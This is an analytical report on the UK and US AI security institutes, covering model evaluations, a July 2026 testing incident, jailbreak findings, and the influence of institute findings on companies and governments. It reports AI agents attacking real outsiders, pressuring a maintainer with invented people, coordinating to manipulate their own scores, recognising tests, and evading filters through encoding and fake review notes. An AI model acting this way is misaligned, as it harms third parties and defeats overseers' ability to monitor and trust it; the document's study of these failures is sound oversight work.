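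The next major test of a DeepSeek model used a more elaborate method and drew more detailed criticism. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, but DeepSeek's own results put it close to models only two months old.

CAISI's method comes from school examinations, where a statistician can estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

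p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), its chance of success is 50%. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts each θ to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance.

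A single score doesn't show how uneven the results were. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within a few percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics benchmarks. But it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on capture-the-flag challenges, 44% to 78% on converting programs from one language to another, and 46% to 79% on abstract reasoning. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced the large overall gap to these last three benchmarks and questioned each one. CAISI had run only part of the capture-the-flag benchmark and extrapolated, the program conversion benchmark was private, and CAISI had scored the abstract reasoning benchmark differently from the public ranking. CAISI also gave its five subject areas equal weight, so the single abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together.

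Brand and Lambert also objected that CAISI had tested coding with a simple set-up, not the specialised tools that companies train their models to work with. Another index, from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. Lambert, however, thought closed models were further ahead than Brand did.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and noted that an independent index showed a steady gap where CAISI saw a widening one. Lutnick's language makes the suspicion understandable. But CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly after seeing the results. It could still have chosen a slanted set at the start, which is how Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor won extra convictions. CAISI has also published findings favourable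 to Chinese companies. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2.

The best check is to see whether a different institute with different tests gets a similar answer.

| Tester and date | Open model | What they tested | Closest earlier closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
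| US, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| UK, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| US, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| US, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

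Both institutes matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of the same earlier model. Their figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ more, but they don't contradict each other, because one covers five subjects and the other covers only short cyber tasks. The "eight months behind" figure is best read as the result of one reasonable choice of tests.

CAISI's choice of models is harder to defend than its statistics. It can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish what it likes about it, but it depends on the goodwill of American companies for access to their models. Its safety reports on particular systems had ended by August 2026, and the public has learned more from CAISI about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the American models that most Americans use.

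### What stays private

UK AISI does not publish the details of its most hazardous tasks. Its stated reason is that a question testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon may contain useful hints, and so may a good answer. The American centre also keeps its sensitive biology questions private.

Secrecy also keeps a test useful, because published questions may end up in the text that companies use to train models, and a high score may then reflect memory. On an unpublished programming benchmark, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its model between two later versions of Opus on standard coding tests. But outsiders have to trust that the private test is fair. CAISI reduced this problem a little by first reproducing Z.ai's scores on public benchmarks, which showed that it was running the model properly.

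Companies have commercial reasons to keep results quiet. Testers of an unreleased model learn that it exists, how good it is and where its safeguards fail, all of which would interest a competitor. Testers therefore probably have to promise some confidentiality before most companies will give them access. A government may also want to keep certain findings from hostile states, such as which kind of attack works best against systems it has not yet protected.

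These are all respectable reasons, but a reader who sees no result can't tell which of them applies, or whether the real reason was embarrassment. Institutes can reduce this doubt by naming the models they have tested and publishing their methods, number of test runs and error margins. They can also share their tools. AISI's testing software, Inspect, has been freely available since 2024, and CAISI uses it.

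### When a test went wrong

In July 2026 AISI had to decide how much to publish about its own mistakes. It was testing seven models on simulated networks, with internet access and without the companies' filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped every run within an hour and reviewed all 122 over the following days.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the internet, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

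AISI published this account on 4 August, a week after the alarm. It had first told GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. AISI also disclosed its own part in the incident. In some runs, its faulty instructions had made the task look impossible by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders, and no system monitored the runs in real time. The institute had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The model also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions were only part of the explanation.

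Anthropic said the incident called for "a broader conversation" about testing such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Much of AISI's 35-page technical report concerns the institute's own failings, which makes it hard to believe that incidents like this were a stunt to advertise powerful products. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether they were.

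An organisation that investigates itself still has a conflict of interest. AISI planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic ran a separate investigation. AISI and Anthropic published their findings on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, and noted that AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) added that the institute had worked extensively on isolating and monitoring its tests.

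The most important question was whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were unsound. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated.

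## Have their findings changed what AI companies do?

AI companies have fixed faults in their products after government testers reported them privately, according to the companies' own accounts, some of which are detailed. There is much less evidence that published findings have had a similar effect. The institutes' published tools have changed how other people test models, but there is no public record of a company delaying or changing a release because of a published government finding.

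### Repairs after private reports

Most public information about these repairs dates from September 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with the British and American institutes. Both institutes had attacked several versions of the filters around Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, adding a false note that a person had reviewed a request could get it past the filter, and the company closed that gap. The testers also found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works for many requests. It worked by encoding the conversation so that the filters didn't recognise it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because blocking that encoding alone would have left others open.

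OpenAI's main example was ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. The American centre found two security flaws in it and combined them with hidden instructions that the agent obeyed. The attack worked about half the time and let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, LLMBase's summary of OpenAI's account. AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those protections and versions of the models with some protections removed.

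Companies don't always finish these repairs before launch. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still patching a jailbreak, found by AISI, that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card, the safety document it published with the model, and added that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

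Officials give totals but few details. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's then director, Beaumont (2025), reported that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament that March, Narayan (2026) referred to "a large number" that companies had addressed before release. Beaumont also mentioned 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but that figure counts successful attacks in a public competition. Many of them exploited the same few weaknesses, so the figure is a poor guide to how many repairs companies needed to make.

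Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. NIST, the American centre's parent agency, cited their blog posts as proof of "concrete security improvements", and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* pointed readers to them. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also attributed the discoveries to the companies. These reports all draw on the same two accounts, so they don't corroborate one another.

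The accounts are still believable, because a company gains little by inventing a serious flaw in its own product and the testers could contradict a false description. But companies choose which repairs to describe, and neither they nor the institutes publish how many flaws the institutes reported, how many the companies fixed, or how many of the fixes held up on retesting. If AISI had reported 40 flaws and a company had fixed 25, both could truthfully describe the fixes without mentioning the other 15 flaws.

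The British government doesn't measure this result either. DSIT's only indicator for its goal of "technology you can trust" is the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content online. That figure can't show whether AISI's work makes models safer.

The repairs also do not make a model permanently secure. In February 2026, UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By then, companies had spent at least several months repairing their safeguards with the institute's help.

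### Has a published finding changed a release?

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that AISI's findings inform companies' decisions about deployment. This could easily be true even if outsiders see no sign of it. For example, a company that learns of a serious flaw a week before launch might postpone the launch without disclosing the original date.

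A public finding is less likely to affect a launch, because an institute usually publishes its results after the company has announced the model. It could still lead the company to withdraw the model or restrict who uses it. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) The finding is specific enough for OpenAI to answer point by point, but AISI's index of its work lists no response from the company.

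The closest public example is Anthropic's response to incidents in which its models misbehaved on outside testers' systems, as Mythos 5 did at AISI. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most of its staff's use of frontier agents. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. The incidents did change company practice, but Anthropic would have had reason to respond to the misbehaviour even if nobody had published anything, and some of the new conditions applied to the testers.

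### Tools and advice

AISI has had a clearer public influence through Inspect, its free testing software. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own system, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Other governments also use Inspect, and METR has built its testing platform on it. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, reported that Inspect had more than 240 contributors and a companion library of more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

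Inspect spread because it saved people work, so its success is weak evidence that companies act on unwelcome findings. Inspect also mostly affects testers, since a company can run its tests on it and release the model whatever the results. But shared software makes it easier for an outsider to repeat a test and check a company's claim. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Inspect could become the standard tool for public bodies, commercial testers and AI companies.

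The AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes to have a similar influence on how companies develop models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it set out the practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. It says that AI has advanced faster than several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that some dangers now arise during development, before there is a product to release. Testing a finished model would come too late for those dangers. AISI wants to develop better methods with the companies, and these could later become formal technical standards.

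AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It could not have done so anyway, and saying this may reassure companies whose cooperation it needs. But companies need pressure from customers or the threat of regulation to adopt a best practice that takes time or money. It is too early to tell whether they will adopt AISI's recommendations.

### Promises without penalties

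Companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of what to expect. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. Each company was to define in its policy what level of risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't, it was not to develop or deploy the model. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

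By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| First published a policy | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Early 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| Not by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

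The companies in the first row published before they made the Seoul promise, so it can't have been the reason, though they may have responded to earlier pressure. The British government had encouraged companies to publish safety policies before the Bletchley summit, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The seven that published in early 2025 are better evidence that the Seoul promise had an effect, because they published around its deadline, and that timing is hard to explain otherwise. AISI had also helped by holding a conference for companies on how to write such policies.

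Eight of the 20 companies had published nothing ten months after the deadline, and they faced no penalty. Some of them no longer build frontier models, so that may not matter much. Z.ai's failure to publish matters more, because its GLM-5.2 was among the strongest open-weight models that the institutes tested in 2026.

Publishing a policy is also easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: others can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences.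 The Seoul commitments partly met the first condition but did little to meet the other two.

Any policies published since then are harder to credit to Seoul, because California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.

Governments and companies have continued to make voluntary agreements. In October 2026, the White House and several leading companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but noted that it left questions open. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Both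 agreements are too recent to have a record of compliance.

### The face-analysis audits

The best historical test of whether public findings change AI products is "Gender Shades", a 2018 audit of a simpler technology, commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' software on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three companies' software did worst on women with darker skin, and the audit led IBM to update its system.

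For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the same three companies again in August 2018, using the same photographs. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Error rate for everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
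| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies the audit named had released new versions and cut their errors sharply, most of all for the group it had highlighted. Amazon's software made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misjudged almost a third of darker-skinned women, about the same share as IBM's and Megvii's had before the audit.

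This is what one would expect if public naming works, but the study's design can't prove that it does. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved too. For example, if Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, it would have fallen by about as many percentage points as Microsoft's did. The study also covered only five companies, and the three in the first audit may have differed from the other two in ways that made them quicker to improve.

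The auditors had sent the named companies their results before publishing them, so the study can't separate the effect of a private report from that of public embarrassment. The companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so some of the improvement could have been specific to that test.

Later research gives some reason for this last concern. Companies had fixed much of the fault that the audit measured, but researchers still found related faults. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned that an audit may affect only the task and groups it covers, and found gaps in performance on other face-analysis tasks. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley and colleagues added noise and blur to photographs and found that face detectors from Amazon, Google and Microsoft failed more often on people who were older or had darker skin.

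When the second audit publicly named Amazon, the company disputed the audit's methods. It suspended police use of its face-recognition software in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, and IBM left the general face-recognition business the same week. The audits had given critics evidence, but the protests probably determined the timing.

AISI could publicly compare named companies, a method the face auditors pioneered, but it has often chosen not to. Its Trends Report doesn't compare named developers, which makes it harder for customers or journalists to put pressure on the worst performer. Unlike the face auditors, AISI needs companies to give it access to their models, and it might lose that access by naming them.

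### Who deserves the credit?

When a company fixes a fault that an institute reported, it may have done so for other reasons. Customers or insurers may have demanded the fix, or the company's engineers may have wanted it out of professional pride.

Other people are looking for the same faults. Anthropic lists the British and American institutes as outside testers alongside METR, and its own teams test models before release. It also invites security researchers to report ways around the cyber safeguards of its Fable 5 model through a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws (Anthropic). If one of those researchers reported a jailbreak a few days before AISI reported the same one, AISI could truthfully say that it had found a flaw the company then fixed, even though the company would have fixed it anyway.

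The same difficulty affects AISI's evidence that safeguards are improving. AISI may have contributed to the 40-fold increase in the effort needed to jailbreak models, but the Trends Report doesn't estimate how much. AISI also found that some models have stronger safeguards than others. The major developers all have access agreements with the institute, so access to its testers can't by itself explain the difference. Some of the difference must come from how much each company spends on safeguards and how highly it values them.

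The best evidence that an institute made a difference is that it found a flaw the company's own staff had missed. The companies say government testers found several of these, including the two in ChatGPT Agent. Someone else, perhaps an attacker, might have found them later, so the institutes can at least claim credit for the earlier repair. They could make that claim easier to check if, after each repair, they published when they reported the flaw, when the company fixed it, whether the company already knew about it, and whether the fix worked when retested.

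## Have their findings changed what governments do?

Governments have quoted advisory bodies when announcing plans, and California wrote much of one expert panel's advice into law. It is harder to prove that the advice caused the decisions, because a minister who cites a finding may have already decided and wanted support. In each of the three cases below, from California, London and Washington, the relevant questions are who cited the finding, what they then decided, and whether they would probably have decided the same without it.

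### The letter to the prime minister

On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter about AI companies' growing use of AI to build AI. Burnham asked the institute to publish it the next afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also answered questions that Monday from the Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs that scrutinises the prime minister.

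The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, gives the background. AI agents at these companies already write and run code and carry out experiments, although people still set the priorities and judge the results. If AI systems did all this work without human involvement, each generation would build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Models might then improve too fast for anyone to measure their abilities or test safeguards for them.

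De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Their main conclusion was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They believed this but were "highly uncertain" even that it could happen, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

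The most detailed public summary of their evidence is a German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). Some of its figures concern how much research AI already does. OpenAI reported that for each day its researchers worked, the agents they directed did almost six days' worth of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimated from the companies' internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

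About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people had read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Reading so few might be acceptable if AI systems could reliably check the rest, but when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of the known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. It also recognised 85% of AISI's tests as tests, despite attempts to disguise them, so its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

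The letter also covered a real failure in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

The evidence on oversight is stronger than the evidence on self-improvement, because AISI can test a model but cannot inspect a company's research department. It had to rely on what companies chose to measure and share about the pace of research. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester sees them, as ai-monitor noted, so even pre-deployment access can come too late.

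### What Burnham did with it

Burnham read the AISI letter's main conclusion aloud to the committee and sent its members a two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). The Danish journalist Fischer-Nielsen (2026) wrote in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* that the AISI letter had raised eyebrows around the world. Fischer-Nielsen's newspaper noted that Burnham's government had been more lenient towards AI than the rest of Europe, so the letter's most prominent reader, Burnham, was not already committed to strict rules.

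Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which the prime minister will chair, and proposed four "guardrails" for governments to agree on:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

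Britain leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants the group's members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. AISI's task is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The government did not announce any new legal power over AI developers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they can still refuse both. The second and third guardrails describe what a regulator could normally demand, but for now they are proposals for an international agreement. The one bill in the announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is binding, but it deals with cyber security and would not let anyone stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous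 model. It toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends the rules to data centres and IT providers, and requires these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

### What would have happened without the letter?

Much of the announcement had other causes. On Thursday 26 November, three days before the date of the letter, a cyberattack led the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take its online services down. The DWP is the government's biggest-spending department, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline* (2026). Burnham told the committee that the attackers had used AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, pointed out that Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" this.

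| Step | When or why it began | Likely without the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham's calls to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 28 November, the day before the date of the letter | Yes |
| Another £500m for testing frontier AI, cyber-defence and protecting public services | In the Budget, before the letter | Yes |
| Investigation of the attack and a review of every department's defences | After the DWP attack | Yes |
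| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Already before Parliament | Yes |
| Standards from AISI | Announced 30 November, but AISI had proposed best practices in October | Probably, though perhaps more slowly |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced 30 November | Unclear |
| Four guardrails and the Manchester Compact | Announced 30 November | Some G20 initiative on AI is likely; the emphasis on human control is less certain |

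Political pressure had also been building for months. By early September, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, had written to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD urging a treaty on superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since the new government took office in July. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months put together, according to Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026).

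But the attacks can't explain everything Burnham announced. People using AI to break into a ministry is a reason to improve its defences, but not evidence that AI is about to build its own successors. The NCSC also stressed that the recent attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. The Prime Minister's Office attributed Burnham's emphasis on self-improvement and human control to conversations over the previous few days with AISI and the heads of AI companies. AISI's advice therefore probably did influence the prime minister, but much of that influence came in private, before publication.

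Publishing the letter mainly helped Burnham to persuade other people. It gave MPs and other governments a reason to take the warning seriously without having to trust a politician, and something to hold the prime minister to. Two days later, Barker (2026) published *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

The uncertainty expressed in the letter may help explain why Burnham chose the steps he did. A minister might set up a committee on a 5% chance of serious danger, for instance, but want a 50% chance before proposing a law that restricts a valuable industry. Two experts who say they are highly uncertain can easily persuade a minister that the chance is above 5% without persuading them that it is close to 50%. Taking only the smaller steps is reasonable as long as they produce better evidence. If they don't, the minister's estimate could stay between 5% and 50% indefinitely.

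Some critics think even the easy steps address an imaginary problem. In *Hyster-AI* (Higgins, 2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins called the fear of recursive self-improvement an unfounded panic and wrote that fears of AI spiralling out of human control "aren't based in actual reality", though he granted that the idea is concerning on its face. The disagreement is largely about whether companies will move from agents that do much of the research to agents that do all of it. De Zoete and Burnikell did not claim to know, and the institute's primer says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Higgins's objection has less force against the rest of the letter, because the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not depend on AI being able to build its own successors.

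The Manchester Compact would need the support of the United States, where most of the leading developers are. But in September President Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the summit in November 2027 to act.

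### After the Mythos evaluation

The second case began when AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had already described the model's hacking abilities, so officials who reacted that month may have been responding to Anthropic's description rather than AISI's tests.

AISI's evaluation gave those officials a reason to believe Anthropic, because AISI had no product to sell. Governments could also see from AISI's later tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the problem would not go away if one company behaved responsibly. They could not have learned this from Anthropic's announcement.

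Cyber agencies were the easiest audience to reach. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already worked with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI, and its advice to organisations after evaluating Mythos Preview was the kind that a cyber agency gives anyway. By late November the NCSC had said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. The Bank of England also warned that month of risks from frontier models, The Straits Times reported. But by then seven months had passed, other companies had released models with similar skills, and criminals had begun to use AI in real attacks, so either warning would have been likely even if AISI had never tested Mythos Preview.

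The White House acted sooner, issuing an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" in early June 2026. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the order focuses on voluntary preclearance, in which companies can choose to have the government check a model before release. The order came less than two months after the Mythos evaluation and dealt with a problem that the evaluation had made vivid. But timing alone is weak evidence that the evaluation led to the order, because much else was happening in Washington. In the same week, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law, its chief executive met congressional leaders, and two House members, one from each party, were circulating a draft bill.

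Even if Mythos Preview did influence the order, officials may have been responding to the model itself or to Anthropic's account of it, rather than to the test by Britain's AISI. An official document that cited the test results as a reason for a decision would be stronger evidence of AISI's influence.

The preclearance order kept testing voluntary, but some proposals that month went further. OpenAI proposed requiring an evaluation by CAISI, the American centre, before release. Khan observed that under this proposal CAISI could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Both companies had worked with the institutes for years, and both made government testing central to their proposals, which suggests the institutes had at least shown that such testing was practical.

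AISI's cyber tests most clearly reached a head of government through AISI itself. Woollacott reported that the November letter repeated the institute's estimates of how fast AI's cyber abilities had grown up to February, and added that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Mythos Preview was one of those models, so its alarming April result, which by itself covered only one product, had by November become part of a trend that a prime minister could cite.

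### How California changed its mind

California is the best evidence that published advice can become law, though the advice came from a temporary panel of academics, not an institute that tests models. In August 2024 the state legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused or, in some cases, threatened to cause a catastrophe.

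Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, although a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and said that regulation should rest on evidence and science. He also mentioned that the US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. An advisory body's unfinished work became part of the case against a binding law, which is a mild example of the delay that critics of the institutes had feared.

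Newsom asked three experts to help design something better: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. The group drew on the history of other industries, including tobacco, where companies had known more about the harm from their products than they told the public. It concluded that governments should "trust but verify", and took no position on any particular bill.

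Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, which at first aimed to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. On 9 July, 22 days after the final report, he added requirements for companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, crediting the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed its predecessor.

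| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Companies should publish how they test models and manage risks | Adopted for frontier safety; it does not require companies to reveal where their training data came from |
| Companies should report serious incidents to the government | Adopted; members of the public can report them too |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | Adopted, mainly for employees who work on serious risks |
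| Outside experts should assess models, with legal protection for researchers who do so in good faith | Mostly left out; companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators but need not use any |
| The law should choose which companies to cover by more than computing power, and keep the test up to date | Partly adopted; it combines computing power with revenue, and a state agency recommends updates each year |

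Lawmakers mostly left out the recommendation that matters most to the institutes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The law therefore adopted the "trust" in the working group's slogan more fully than the "verify". Companies must publish accounts of what they do, but in most cases nobody has a right to test whether those accounts are true.

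The working group probably made a difference. Wiener added its main ideas to the bill within weeks and credited the group. The bill's preamble mentions the group, and Newsom's office presented the law as building on its report. No similar record connects the Mythos evaluation to the American order. The group also had an advantage that AISI lacks, because Newsom had asked for its advice and the bill needed his signature.

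Even so, California would probably have passed some law on frontier AI without the report. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, before the draft report came out. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June. On 1 July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. The largest developers had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety policies, so a law requiring this meant less change for them than it would have a year earlier.

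SB 53 was also easier for a governor to sign because it dropped the shutdown requirement and the broad right to sue over catastrophes. But it still determined which models to cover partly by the computing power used to train them, much like the bill Newsom had criticised for focusing on the largest models. The report may have persuaded Newsom that this was reasonable, since the working group thought computing power was a useful first filter if combined with other measures. It may also have given him a respectable reason to accept a weaker bill, if he wanted one. Either way, the report probably had more effect on what the law contained and how easily it passed than on whether California passed one at all.

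Its influence has since spread beyond the state. OpenAI's federal proposal of June 2026 cited SB 53, the RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois as evidence of an emerging consensus. It suggested that Congress adopt their common elements nationally and then override the state laws. Khan warned that if Congress overrode the state laws before federal rules were ready, there could be a period with no working rules. SB 53 is already in force, with definitions and penalties, but CAISI has not yet developed some of the tests that a federal law would need.

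### What governments have done with the International AI Safety Report

Governments have used the International AI Safety Report mostly as background for summits. An interim version came out days before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition less than two weeks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and the second shortly before the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Delegates therefore had a common account of the evidence, but this didn't make them agree.

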